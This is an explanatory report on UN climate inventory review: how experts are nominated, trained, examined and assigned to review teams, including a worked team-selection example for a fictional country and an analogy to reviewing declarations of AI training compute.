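# Reviewer Rosters, Training and Confidentiality Rules in UN Climate Inventory Review, and Their Use for Reviewing AI Training Compute

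## What a greenhouse gas inventory review is

In a greenhouse gas inventory review, experts from other countries check the emissions figures that a government reports to the United Nations. The reporting governments are Parties to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which states later made the Kyoto Protocol (1997) and the Paris Agreement (2015). Each Party estimates how much greenhouse gas its country emits and absorbs, compiles the estimates in an inventory and sends it to the Convention's secretariat in Bonn. Experts nominated by other governments then read the inventory, question the officials who compiled it and publish their findings.

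Only the state that reports an emissions figure can fully document it. The evidence lies in its fuel statistics, factory returns and forest surveys, and some of it is secret because a chemicals firm may not want competitors to know its output, or an army may not want to reveal its fuel use. Other states cannot repeat the measurement, but they have to decide whether to believe it. Collective totals also depend on these self-reported figures. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) uses them to calculate that emissions from Annex I Parties, the industrialised and former Eastern bloc countries on the Convention's first list, have fallen by 31.0 per cent since 1990, excluding land use and forestry.

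### What an inventory contains

Most lines of an inventory come from one piece of arithmetic:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is how much of something people did in a year, and the emission factor is how much gas each unit of it releases. If a country's kilns make 10 million tonnes of clinker, the intermediate product in cement-making, and each tonne releases about 0.52 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the limestone, the entry is 5.2 million tonnes. A reviewer can check the 0.52 against chemistry and the factors that other countries use. The 10 million is harder to check. If the country has only one cement company, that number is the company's output, which it may have good reasons to keep private.

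The UNFCCC rules for reporting under the Paris Agreement, which Parties adopted at Katowice in December 2018, set most of the other requirements. Compilers must follow the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which offer methods in tiers, from simple defaults to detailed national data. Inventories must cover seven gases and five sectors (energy, industry, agriculture, land use and forestry, waste) for every year from 1990, and the latest year may be no more than two years old. Developing countries that lack the capacity may report fewer gases and fewer years. Compilers submit common reporting tables, which contain the figures, and a national inventory document, which explains where they came from. They must also identify their "key categories", the sources that together account for 95 per cent of the total, estimate how uncertain the figures are, and explain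 any change to figures for earlier years.

A table cell without a number needs a code. "NO" means that the activity does not occur in the country, "NE" that the country did not estimate the emissions, "IE" that the emissions appear elsewhere in the tables, and "C" that the figure is confidential. A Party may use "NE" for a source it considers too small to matter, but only if the source's emissions are below 0.05 per cent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower.

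Parties should calculate carbon dioxide from burning fuel, the largest item in most inventories, in two ways. One calculation uses the fuel burned by power stations, factories and vehicles. The other, called the reference approach, uses the fuel that entered the national economy. The two results should roughly agree, so an outsider can check one against the other, and a government that wanted to understate these emissions would have to falsify both sets of statistics consistently.

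### Who does what

The Party measures its own emissions and must keep an archive of the data, the emission factors and the results of past reviews. During a review, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer questions. The secretariat agrees the dates, picks the team from a roster of experts, supplies the software and edits the report. In a full review, the expert review team, not the secretariat, makes the findings. The team's members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, and are collectively responsible for the report.

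What happens to the report next depends on the treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, the secretariat publishes it, and other Parties can use it in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". In this process, the Party answers written questions, then presents its record and takes more questions in an open session. A compliance committee of 12 elected experts has narrow powers and cannot impose penalties. It opens a case when a Party has failed to file a mandatory report, but in such a case it may not examine the content of what the Party has filed. It can take up faulty content only if a report shows "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules and the Party consents.

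Nobody has yet settled what "significant and persistent" means. In UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), the senior experts who direct the teams recorded that they had a critical role in helping the committee find criteria for the phrase. For now, a Party that files a poor inventory on time risks a critical public report and difficult questions, and whether these are enough to deter it depends on how much it minds them.

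### The three formats and the timetable

A team can work in three ways. In an in-country review, the experts travel to the Party and meet the people who built the inventory. In a centralized review, they gather in one place, often Bonn, and may review several Parties in the same week. In a desk review, they work remotely.

The review formats differ in how closely the experts can examine the evidence. Under the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, which governed Annex I inventories before the Paris rules replaced them, only in-country teams were asked to follow the "paper trail" from data collection to the reported estimate. Desk reviews, which only experienced experts could conduct, concentrated on old problems and large recalculations. A visit can also save the host time on written replies. Transparency Partnership's *The Technical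 Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of slides for a February 2026 workshop, lists these replies among the time-consuming parts of the process and suggests using the visit to settle open questions face to face.

A visit and its dates both require the Party's consent. Under the Paris rules, a Party should receive a visit for its first biennial transparency report (BTR) and at least two visits in any ten years. The BTR is due every two years and contains or accompanies the inventory. Developing countries that need flexibility may choose a centralized review instead of a visit. A Party should have a desk review no more than once in five years.

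The same deadlines apply to all three formats. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of Cuba, that review took place in Bonn from 4 to 8 May 2026. The table shows the latest date the rules allow for each step of a review held that week; the actual steps may have come earlier. Dates in brackets apply to a developing country that uses the extra time available to it.

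| Step | Deadline | For a review on 4–8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and Party agree the week | 14 weeks before | 26 January |
| Secretariat composes the team | 10 weeks before | 23 February |
| Team sends its first questions | 4 weeks before | 6 April |
| Party answers | 2 weeks after the request (3) | 20 April (27 April) |
| Team gives the Party its draft findings | End of the review week | 8 May |
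| Team sends the draft report | 2 months after the week | 8 July |
| Party comments | 1 month after receipt (3) | 8 August (8 October) |
| Team completes the report | 1 month after the comments | 8 September (8 November) |

According to UNFCCC's *FAQ's on the operationalization of the Enhanced Transparency Framework*, these steps take at least seven and a half months, or nine and a half with the extra time. The limit is twelve months from the start of the process. The published report therefore covers emissions from about three years earlier, because the inventory was already up to two years old when the Party filed it.

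### Three layers of rules

The oldest form of inventory review is the one under the Convention itself. Annex I Parties have had to file inventories every year since the 1990s, and the 2014 version of the review guidelines required an annual expert review of each Party's inventory. The review team could identify "issues", meaning failures to follow the reporting requirements, and sort them under headings such as transparency, completeness and accuracy. It could recommend improvements but had to keep political judgement out of the report. If the Party and the team could not agree, the Party's explanation went into a separate section.

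Two provisions in those reviews gave Parties some reason to respond, if only to avoid criticism in the report. When a Party did not answer questions or supply the necessary data, the team had to assume that the inventory broke the rules and say so in the report. When a Party had ignored the same issue through three successive reviews, the report had to include a prominent paragraph stating the number of reviews.

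Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol added a second layer of review for countries with binding emission targets. According to an annual UNFCCC report on these reviews, they covered everything in the existing Convention review plus topics specific to the Protocol. These reviews mattered more because a Party's inventory determined whether it had met its target, and because Parties could trade emission units based on it. If a Party did not correct a doubtful estimate, the review team could replace it with a deliberately conservative one. The team could also list an unresolved problem as a "question of implementation", which went to a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. That branch could suspend a country's right to trade, as it did with Greece in 2008 over faults in the Greek inventory system. The Protocol's second and last round of targets ended in 2020.

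Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, the third layer, extends expert review to every Party that files a report. Developing countries previously went through a separate, lighter "technical analysis". The UNFCCC decision with the detailed rules made the first biennial transparency reports (BTRs) due by 31 December 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Besides inventories, the new review teams consider a Party's progress towards its nationally determined contribution, the climate pledge it sets for itself, and the support that richer countries give to poorer ones.

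The wider reach came with tighter limits on what a team may conclude. A Paris team issues a "recommendation" when a Party has missed a binding requirement and an "encouragement" when it has missed an optional one. It may not judge whether a Party's pledge or domestic policies are adequate, or whether a developing country that claims flexibility needs it. The review must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of sovereignty. Nothing in the Paris rules lets a team replace the Party's estimate with its own.

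Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, thought that simply extending the old review procedures to all Parties was unlikely to work. All four had long experience of inventories or their review, and they credited the earlier reviews with real improvements in what Parties reported. But they pointed out that progress towards a self-chosen pledge is politically sensitive and less standardised than the accounting under Kyoto, so reviewers would have to use more judgement on a more delicate subject.

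The sequence of treaties suggests a trade-off between how much power reviewers have and how many countries they cover. Kyoto reviewers had the strongest powers, but only over a limited group of countries with binding targets, while Paris reviewers cover nearly every country and can compel almost nothing. No climate treaty has yet combined Kyoto's powers with the Paris Agreement's membership. However, Annex I countries accepted the Kyoto system for years, so states do sometimes accept review by bodies with real powers.

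### The reviews of Annex I inventories that still run

Annex I Parties still file an inventory every April, but for almost all of them the annual expert review has ended. In UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), governments decided that Parties to the Paris Agreement would also use the Paris rules for their Convention inventories, starting from the date of the first BTRs. In years when a BTR is due, a team reviews the inventory and the BTR together. In other years, the secretariat carries out only a "simplified review" of the inventory, without a team.

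The first simplified cycle ran from April to August 2025. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) describes a series of mostly automated tests on the reporting tables. Staff looked for missing gases and sectors, large recalculations, and gaps of more than 5 per cent between the two ways of calculating emissions from fuel. They also flagged any year-to-year jump more than three standard deviations from the average for that series, and any emission factor well outside the range that other developed countries reported. Japan filed on 25 April, received the draft on 21 May and commented on 18 June. The secretariat published the result on 27 June, nine weeks after the filing. According to the report, all drafts went out within six weeks of submission, but the dates in its table show that the United Kingdom waited 57 days.

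The cycle covered 41 Parties and produced 7,712 findings, many of them unimportant. In *Report back on requests from the second BTR LRs meeting*, a presentation, Torres (2026), a member of the secretariat's inventory unit, traced 1,544 of the findings, a fifth of the total, to three Parties whose tables had blank cells where "NO" had stood before. Difficulties with new reporting software may explain the blanks. Torres also reported that the secretariat lacked the resources for experts to read the explanatory documents in the time available, and that when it tried using AI to read them, the results were not accurate without people to check them. Tests of this kind catch slips and oddities, but an invented series that changed smoothly from year to year and stayed close to other countries' factors would probably pass, leaving it for a full review team to examine.

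The second BTRs are due on 31 December 2026, so the rules provide for no simplified cycle that year. The next one is in 2027. Annex I Parties filed their inventories in the spring as usual, and UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) already lists some of them as parts of the second BTR. Teams are still reviewing the first BTRs and had completed 50 reviews by the end of 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. The lead reviewers expect BTR reviews to continue through 2027, if funding continues.

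The old Convention rules still apply to countries outside the Paris Agreement, though these countries may use the Paris rules instead. The United States is the only Annex I country in this group. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) recounts that President Trump announced the American exit from the agreement on the day of his inauguration in 2025. The United States had filed no 2025 inventory by that October, and its row in UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) is blank. The old guidelines advise teams against reviewing a Party that has supplied no inventory report, and the review process has no means of producing the missing report.

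### The counterpart in AI

The compute used to train an AI model can be calculated in a similar way. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is commonly estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days come to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a compute declaration, a developer would report this figure to a treaty body. A treaty threshold would be the level, say 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a model had to be declared or came under some limit. The chip counts, hours and speeds are in the developer's training logs, much as the clinker tonnage is in the cement company's books, and the developer has its own reasons to keep them private. No treaty currently sets such a threshold, and no international body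 receives or reviews compute declarations.

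## How experts are nominated, trained and examined

The secretariat can put someone on a review team only if they are on the UNFCCC roster of experts and have passed the required examinations. Governments and intergovernmental organisations decide who joins the roster. The secretariat runs the examinations, and under the Paris rules even experienced reviewers must pass at least one before they serve.

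### From application to invitation

Experts who want to review other countries' inventories nominate themselves, according to UNFCCC's *Roster of Experts*. They ask the secretariat for access to an online portal, fill in a profile and submit it to their national focal point, the government office that deals with the secretariat. They cannot change the profile after submitting it, and the secretariat does not process incomplete profiles. The focal point, or an official known as the roster custodian, then approves or rejects the nomination in the portal. Intergovernmental organisations have contact points who do the same for their own nominees.

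Each candidate also receives an index code, a personal number to enter on the examination form. The secretariat publishes new experts' codes in a file it updates weekly.

The statistician can start studying before the government has replied. According to UNFCCC's *Training programmes for expert reviewers*, anyone may read or download the course materials, but only people on the roster may take the examinations.

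Examinations take place in set periods, with five in 2023 and five in 2024. For the first period of 2025, candidates registered between 13 and 26 January and could ask the trainers questions in a live session on 6 February. They could take their examinations at any time from 10 to 23 February. Those who failed could retake them between 28 February and 9 March, according to UNFCCC's *Questions related to the Training programme for BTR technical expert review* (2025), and the secretariat issued certificates afterwards. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, an outside body, provides the examination platform.

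Registration for the third period of 2026 ran from 20 July to 2 August. The registration form, UNFCCC's *BTR Reviewers Training Programme* (2026), advised candidates to enter no more than three examinations at once, which is also the number a new inventory reviewer needs. It allowed each person no more than three "no-shows" (registering but failing to appear) a year.

A certificate makes the statistician eligible but does not guarantee a seat on a team. Jean, in *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*, described how the secretariat was filling teams for 2026. It surveys experts on when they are free and gives priority to people from the region of the Party under review, to save travel time and money. Certified experts may also decline an invitation.

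### What a government's approval decides

Before the examinations, most candidates are assessed only by their focal point. Each focal point applies its own criteria, and the secretariat told candidates in early 2025 that the waiting time depends on those criteria. It advises candidates to follow up with the focal point themselves. The published steps include no common standard of experience and no appeal against a rejection.

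Anyone a government is willing to nominate can join the roster. The obvious candidates are the officials who compile the country's own inventory, who may well know the work better than anyone else. But a government could also nominate someone inexperienced, or someone it expects to be loyal. The examinations can reveal a lack of knowledge but not loyalty to a government, so other rules have to deal with loyalty once an expert joins a team.

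Experts whose focal point refuses to nominate them or does not answer can take the examinations only if an intergovernmental organisation nominates them. A university researcher who has publicly disputed the government's emissions figures, for example, needs a nomination from that same government or from such an organisation. The course materials are public, so without a nomination the researcher could learn everything the examination covers but could not take it. The nomination requirement also means that the secretariat has no reserve of certified but unaffiliated reviewers.

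The focal point can approve or reject only its own country's candidates, so at this stage one state cannot block another's experts. Experts already on the roster can register for more examinations without new approval. Governments had somewhat finer control under the older training programmes because they nominated people for particular kinds of review, and a nomination for one kind did not automatically lead to an invitation to train for another.

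The roster can also go out of date. It recently reopened after a technical upgrade and for now accepts only new experts. Existing members can ask the secretariat to correct critical details, such as an email address, but they cannot yet revise their listed expertise. Someone who joined as an energy specialist and has since moved into forestry will still appear under energy when the secretariat looks for reviewers.

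### The five Paris courses

Governments adopted the training programme for Paris reviews in 2021. It has five courses, one general and four on particular parts of a biennial transparency report:

- Course A introduces the reporting system and the review process. UNFCCC's *Course A* estimates four to eight hours of study for its five lessons.
- Course B covers inventories. B1 deals with general guidance and matters common to all sectors, and B2 to B6 deal with one sector each.
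- Course C covers a Party's climate pledge. C1 is about how the Party describes the pledge, C2 about tracking progress towards it, C3 about the policies meant to cut emissions, and C4 about emission projections.
- Course D covers the money, technology and training that richer countries provide to poorer ones. According to UNFCCC's *Course D*, it takes about 190 minutes.
- Course E covers the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, a part of the report that experts review only if the Party asks.

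Course A opened in March 2023, courses B to D in September 2023 and course E in December 2024. The examinations an expert has to pass depend on which part of the report they want to review and whether they have reviewed before. The table follows UNFCCC's *Sixth and last progress update on the development of the training programme* (2025), slides that the secretariat presented to governments in June 2025.

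| Part of the report | New reviewers must pass | Experienced reviewers must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A, B1 and at least one of B2–B6 | A |
| Progress towards the pledge | A, C1, C2 and at least one of C3 and C4 | A, C1 and C2 |
| Support to developing countries | A and D | A |
| Adaptation | A and E | A and E |

An expert counts as "experienced" only if they passed the relevant examination under the older system and have also taken part in a review of the same kind. Someone who passed the old inventory examination but never joined a review team has to take course B like any newcomer. The exemptions for C3 and C4 are separate, so an experienced reviewer of policies still has to pass C4 to review projections.

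The exemptions are meant to keep enough reviewers available. In *Overview of the existing training programmes for technical expert reviews* (2019), its evaluation of the older training, the UNFCCC secretariat wrote that ideally every expert would take the examinations of any new programme, but warned that requiring this could leave too few people to do the reviews. Under the exemptions, a veteran inventory reviewer can qualify with one general examination and no new test on emissions accounting, while a newcomer takes three examinations.

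The amount of study also varies considerably by role. The secretariat estimates that a new reviewer of financial support can cover courses A and D in about seven to eleven hours.

### The examination

Candidates take the examination online, at a time they choose within the examination period. It consists of multiple-choice, true-or-false and matching questions, with more marks for harder ones. Some questions in course B involve calculations. The time limit is 70 to 135 minutes, depending on the course. Software scores the answers and shows the result immediately. The pass mark is 65 out of 100.

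All examinations are in English. Candidates who need more time because of the language can have an extra 20 minutes if they tell the secretariat beforehand. All candidates may consult the Paris reporting rules and the 2006 IPCC guidelines during the examination, but they must manage their time. Before the examination period opens, they log in and agree to an honour code.

A candidate has three attempts at each examination in a calendar year. The first is in the main window and the second is in the retake window. Anyone who fails both can register for a third attempt in a later period, and anyone who fails that must wait until the next year. Experts may take the examinations in any order, except that they must take C1 and C2 before C3 and C4.

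Certificates have no fixed expiry date. The secretariat says they are valid "until further information is provided", and holders do not have to retake the examination the following year. This avoids unnecessary re-examination while the rules stay the same, but governments are due to review the Paris reporting rules by 2028 and update them where appropriate. If the rules change much, a certificate from 2023 will show only that its holder knew the old ones, unless the secretariat asks for a new examination.

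### The older training for Annex I inventories

The requirements for reviewers of Annex I inventories used to be more demanding. Under decision 12/CP.9 of 2003, which appears in UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories*, new reviewers and those who had taken part in fewer than two reviews had to pass a basic course before joining a team. Instructors taught it online, and trainees without easy internet access received it on CD-ROM. If funds allowed, the course ended with a seminar, where secretariat staff supervised the examination. Trainees who failed could retake it once if they had done their coursework on time and the retake cost the secretariat nothing. Further courses covered forests and land use, teamwork, and the handling of confidential data.

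Decision 14/CP.20, which governments adopted in 2014, kept this model and aligned the content with the 2006 IPCC guidelines. UNFCCC's *Training Programmes for the Review of Information submitted by Annex I Parties* lists six modules, a general one and one for each of the five inventory sectors. In the taught version, trainees studied for eight weeks while instructors answered questions and monitored their progress. They then met for three days to simulate a centralized review, using real inventories from Annex I Parties. During the simulation, they drafted questions to the Party and wrote review findings. The general examination was closed-book and lasted two hours. The sectoral examination lasted three hours, and from 2019, candidates could consult reference texts.

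This training was thorough, but it reached few people. The secretariat ran 20 rounds between 2004 and 2019, and a typical round had about 30 participants. By August 2019, 414 experts from 100 Parties were eligible to review Annex I inventories, 244 from Annex I countries and 170 from other countries.

The programme tried to widen that group by giving priority to applicants from countries without active reviewers and paying the travel costs of participants from outside Annex I. But the retake rule favoured Annex I candidates, who could retake a failed exam when secretariat staff came to review their country's inventory, or on a trip to Bonn. Developing countries had no such visits. The UNFCCC evaluation found that most of their candidates gave up after failing once, because the retake had to be in person and the secretariat could not pay for it.

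Pass rates in the taught course were also falling, and the secretariat suggested several reasons. Many of the early trainees had helped to write the IPCC guidelines or were compiling inventories for the stricter Kyoto reviews. Later groups included more people with little inventory experience. The 2014 update had also roughly doubled the average length of the courses, which trainees took alongside full-time jobs.

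The evaluation gave the secretariat good reasons to move the examinations online. Its three other training programmes, one for Kyoto reviews and one each for reviews of the wider climate reports from developed and developing countries, already tested people remotely, at lower cost and with easier retakes. The programme for developing-country reports allowed a second attempt in every round, which raised pass rates by 4 to 20 percentage points.

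Open registration wasted staff time. In 2018, the secretariat handled 2,003 individual requests to sit examinations in the developing-country programme, but candidates took only about 670 of those examinations. The present cap on no-shows and the decision to publish the courses without registration both address that kind of waste.

Cheating is harder to prevent in a remote examination. The secretariat worried that candidates would copy or photograph the questions, since it lacked the resources to write many versions. The Paris examinations stay open for two weeks at a time, so early candidates can pass questions on to later ones. An honour code will not stop someone determined to do this. But cheating gains a candidate little, because colleagues on the review team will probably notice a reviewer who knows too little.

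The secretariat also tried written-answer questions, but removed them from the developing-country programme in 2018 because it had too few people to mark them. Scores rose slightly between 2018 and 2019, which the secretariat thought the removal and clearer courses might partly explain. A higher pass rate can therefore result from an easier examination, better-prepared candidates, or both.

### Results since 2023

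The average pass rate in the Paris examinations was 98.5 per cent in 2023, 78.8 per cent in 2024 and 76.6 per cent in the first two periods of 2025. The fall may partly reflect a change in the examinations on offer. In 2023, candidates could take only the examination for course A, the general introduction, and the specialised ones began in 2024. The pass rate in the developing-country programme had also fallen a few years earlier. Every candidate in its first two years passed at the first or second attempt, because many were experienced reviewers, and the rate dropped when more newcomers joined.

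According to the secretariat's slides, over 1,100 "experts" registered in 2023, over 4,200 in 2024 and over 900 in early 2025. Most likely, the secretariat counted the people in each examination period and added the periods together, so someone who registered in three periods was counted three times. The figures are very unlikely to represent different people, since only 1,554 had passed the compulsory course A by May 2025. They do not seem to be examination entries either, because passes in all courses add up to about 6,200, roughly the same as the total registrations, and nearly every entry would have had to result in a pass.

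The number of people who passed each course is a better guide. The April 2024 figures come from UNFCCC's *Training programme of experts for review under the Paris Agreement* (2024), and the May 2025 figures come from the later slides.

| Course | Passed by April 2024 | Passed by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A: overview | 1,082 | 1,554 |
| B1: inventories, general | 227 | 611 |
| B2: energy | 27 | 190 |
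| B3: industry | 33 | 144 |
| B4, B5, B6: other sectors | not listed | 81, 110, 103 |
| C1: description of the pledge | 421 | 850 |
| C2: tracking progress | 408 | 817 |
| C3: policies | 231 | 575 |
| C4: projections | 198 | 482 |
| D: support provided | 190 | 495 |

Online examinations have reached more people. In about two years, 1,554 people passed course A, whereas 773 had taken the older inventory course in the 15 years to 2019. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025), a news report from June, gives 1,700 certified review experts. That is close to the secretariat's 1,554, and the difference may be people who hold another certificate but have not passed course A.

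Course A alone does not qualify anyone to review a report. By May 2025, 655 people were eligible to review inventories, of whom 371 were new reviewers and 284 were experienced. For the other subjects, 696 people could review progress towards pledges, 484 support and 226 adaptation. These groups add up to more than 1,554, so some people must belong to more than one.

Of the new experts, 578 had passed both general courses, A and B1, but only 371 were eligible as inventory reviewers, so about 200 had not yet passed an examination in any sector. Those who qualified had passed in an average of about one and a half of an inventory's five sectors. A pass in one sector, such as waste, does not show that an expert can check emissions from another, such as those from a steelworks.

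The sectoral courses were also the least developed part of the programme. In mid-2025, courses B2 to B6 were available only as downloadable documents because the secretariat had no money for interactive versions. The secretariat's 2019 evaluation found that instructors were most useful in highly technical courses, but under the Paris programme it offers taught courses only when it has the funds. People studying the hardest material therefore have the least help, which may be one reason so few have passed. Another may be that they had less time, since the course B examinations started later than those for courses C and D.

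Language may also affect examination results. In 2019, candidates from Annex I countries averaged 69.1 points in the inventory examination of the developing-country programme, while candidates from other countries averaged 61.4, a little under the pass mark. Holding examinations only in English could explain part of the gap, but so could less experience of compiling inventories or poor internet connections. The secretariat's averages do not separate these causes.

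### What a certificate shows

Someone who passes the exam has shown they know the reporting rules and can find their way around the guidelines under time pressure. This matters because a reviewer who does not know when a Party may leave out an emission source will waste the team's time and may criticise the Party for something the rules allow.

A machine-marked test misses much of a reviewer's work. Reviewers have to read several hundred pages of explanation and decide which of many oddities to ask about. They then have to word each question so that a busy official can answer it, judge whether the answer is good enough, and write a finding that the rest of the team will accept. A multiple-choice question can test whether candidates recognise that a described case breaks a rule, but the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts for them.

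The secretariat saw this problem before the Paris programme existed. Candidates for reviews of developed countries' climate reports took online examinations without attending a seminar, and scored well on average. Once on a team, according to the UNFCCC evaluation, they still needed a lot of guidance on applying the guidelines and drafting a report of acceptable quality, which at times burdened the whole team when time was limited. The secretariat recorded no such complaint about inventory reviewers, many of whom had been through the three-day simulation, but it did not compare the two groups. It recommended extending seminars of that kind to every subject.

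In-person training has happened only on a small scale. The UNFCCC offered sessions in which trainees analysed a mock report, according to a UNFCCC presentation on the 2024 examinations. During the climate talks in Bonn in June 2025, the secretariat held two 90-minute sessions, one on tracking pledges and one on adaptation. Such sessions are easiest to attend for people already travelling to the talks. The secretariat planned more, mainly for new experts, if it could find the money.

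In May 2026, three years after the first Paris examination, the lead reviewers were still asking for practical training "to bridge the gap" between the courses and real reviews, according to the UNFCCC conclusions of their meeting. Their opinion carries weight because they have to correct newcomers' drafts. They did not ask for harder examinations. The cheap online test seems a sensible way to screen many people across many countries, and supervised examinations in Bonn would probably again exclude those who could not afford the trip. A simulated review for those who have already passed would address the lead reviewers' complaint more directly, but it needs instructors and travel money, which the secretariat has struggled to find.

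For now, most newcomers have to learn the practical side during a real review. The 2003 decision already reflected this by offering successful trainees a place on a review "working alongside experienced inventory reviewers". In 2026, the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to look for ways to include more new experts on review teams and to give them more technical support.

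## How review teams are composed and what lead reviewers do

The secretariat picks a team for each review, and new experts learn the work alongside its members. The choice of members affects whether people believe the report, because the reviewed government has to accept that the team understood its inventory, and other governments have to accept that the team was not lenient.

### The composition rules in three review systems

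The rules for reviewing Annex I inventories are in UNFCCC decision 13/CP.20 of 2014. The rules for Kyoto reviews are in decisions 22/CMP.1, 23/CMP.1 and 24/CMP.1 of 2005. The rules for Paris reviews are in the annex to decision 18/CMA.1, mainly paragraphs 175 to 186. Negotiators reused much of the wording from one treaty to the next.

| Subject | Annex I inventories | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
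| Skills | Team covers all inventory sectors | Same, plus registries and emission units | Each significant sector, plus the pledge, support and emissions trading where relevant |
| Country groups | Balance between Annex I and other Parties | Same | Balance between developed and developing countries |
| Geography | "Every effort" at balance within each group | Same | Balance as far as possible |
| Gender | No rule | No rule | Balance as far as possible |
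| Ties to the reviewed Party | No nationals, and nobody the Party nominated or funds | Same | No explicit ban |
| Repeat reviews | No identical team twice running | Same, and not the same lead reviewers | Not the same team twice running |
| Language | One member fluent in the Party's language, if possible | Same | Same |
| Lead reviewers | One from an Annex I Party, one from another Party | Same | One from a developed country, one from a developing country |

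Under the two older decisions, the secretariat had to seek a mix of countries "without compromising" the skills that the review required. The Paris text does not rank either above the other, but it requires the team's combined skills to match the report.

In all three systems, experts serve in a personal capacity, even if the government that nominated them pays for their trip, as the older rules required most Annex I governments to do. The secretariat can hardly check experts' independence in advance, so much depends on their own conduct and on whether their colleagues notice bias.

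The older decisions barred the reviewed Party's nationals from the review team, even if another government had nominated them, and also barred foreigners whom the Party had nominated or was funding. The Paris provisions on teams contain no such ban. According to the UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, experts now sign an agreement that requires them to report potential conflicts of interest. An official who had helped compile the inventory would clearly have a conflict, but someone now has to judge cases that the old rule settled automatically.

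Neither approach keeps out experts from a state that is on bad terms with the Party or competes with it. The composition rules give the Party no veto over individual members, although a visit needs its consent. The rules rely on the team's mix of countries to limit the influence of any hostile member.

The Annex I text bars only a team of "identical composition" from reviewing a Party twice in a row, so read literally, it lets all but one of the members return. Some overlap is useful, since a returning expert knows which problems the Party promised to fix. The Kyoto rules used the same phrase but also barred lead reviewers from reviewing the same Party's inventory two years running. They were stricter still when a Party asked to regain its right to trade emission units, and barred everyone whose review had led to the suspension from the team that considered the request.

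The Paris rules are slightly more favourable to experts nominated by intergovernmental organisations. The older decisions let the secretariat choose them for a review only "exceptionally", when no government nominee had the necessary expertise. The Paris rules do not repeat this restriction.

### Filling the seats for an invented country

An in-country team reviews one Party and has six experts, according to *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*. One is a generalist, who handles matters common to all sectors, and the other five are sector experts. Two of the six also act as lead reviewers. Teams for centralized reviews can be much larger. In 2020, teams of 13 to 24 people each reviewed the biennial reports of four to six Annex I Parties, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of information reported under the Convention* (2020).

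Suppose Arvenia, a fictional industrial country whose officials work in French, is due for a visit under the Paris rules, and fourteen experts are free that week. Suppose also that experts are disqualified if they are Arvenian nationals or are paid by Arvenia, as they were under the older rules.

| Seat | Candidates | Removed, and why | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Arvenian man, Brazilian woman | Arvenian: national of the reviewed Party | Brazilian woman, lead reviewer |
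| Energy | Ghanaian woman, South African man, Canadian man | Ghanaian: has not passed the energy examination. South African: the second lead reviewer must come from a developed country | Canadian man, lead reviewer |
| Industry | Belgian man, Japanese woman | Belgian: Arvenia pays him as a consultant | Japanese woman |
| Agriculture | New Zealand man, Polish man | New Zealander: Canada already represents the UN's group of Western European and other states | Polish man |
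| Land use and forestry | Finnish woman, Cameroonian man | Finn: nobody on the team speaks French yet | Cameroonian man |
| Waste | Dutch woman, Indian man, Vietnamese woman | Dutch: would be the fourth member from a developed country. Indian: would be the fourth man | Vietnamese woman |

The South African in the energy row has led reviews before and could have taken the seat as an ordinary member. But the secretariat needs the Canadian as the second lead reviewer because he is the only experienced reviewer in this pool from a developed country.

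The final team has three members from developed countries and three from developing ones, three women and three men, and at least one member from each of the five UN regional groups. Five of the eight rejected candidates were qualified and had no ties to Arvenia, but were left out because of who else was on the team. Selecting candidates in a different order could have produced a different team.

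Some of these rules are flexible. If the Vietnamese expert fell ill, the secretariat could choose the Indian expert as a replacement, even though the team would then have four men and two women, because the rule requires gender balance only as far as possible. The same applies to language and geography. But the secretariat could not assign the Ghanaian expert to energy before she passed the examination, or pair the Brazilian lead reviewer with another from a developing country.

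Reviewing Arvenia's full BTR would take more seats, to cover its climate pledge and the support it gives to poorer countries. A lead reviewer may come from those fields too, which makes the pairing easier. In 2020, the secretariat found it difficult to assemble balanced teams for two Parties because one had filed its report only in Spanish and the other only in Russian.

When least developed countries and small island states choose a group review, the secretariat must try to include experts from such countries on the review team. The first such review, for several least developed countries, took place in Kigali in May 2026, according to the UNFCCC.

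### What lead reviewers do

Lead reviewers start work well before the review week. Under the Kyoto rules, the two lead reviewers had to write a brief work plan and check that everyone had the necessary documents. The GHG Management Institute's *Lead Reviewers*, a training page for new reviewers, adds that they set the team's priorities and keep its members in touch. It advises newcomers to make an extra effort to contact their lead reviewers before the review begins. The current handbook encourages lead reviewers to promote its use early, so that members know how much time the whole job will take.

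When the Party is a developing country, UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) also advises teams to study the country's capabilities before the review week begins, and lead reviewers to help the team decide which problems deserve attention. A small inventory office that receives sixty equally weighted findings may not know where to start.

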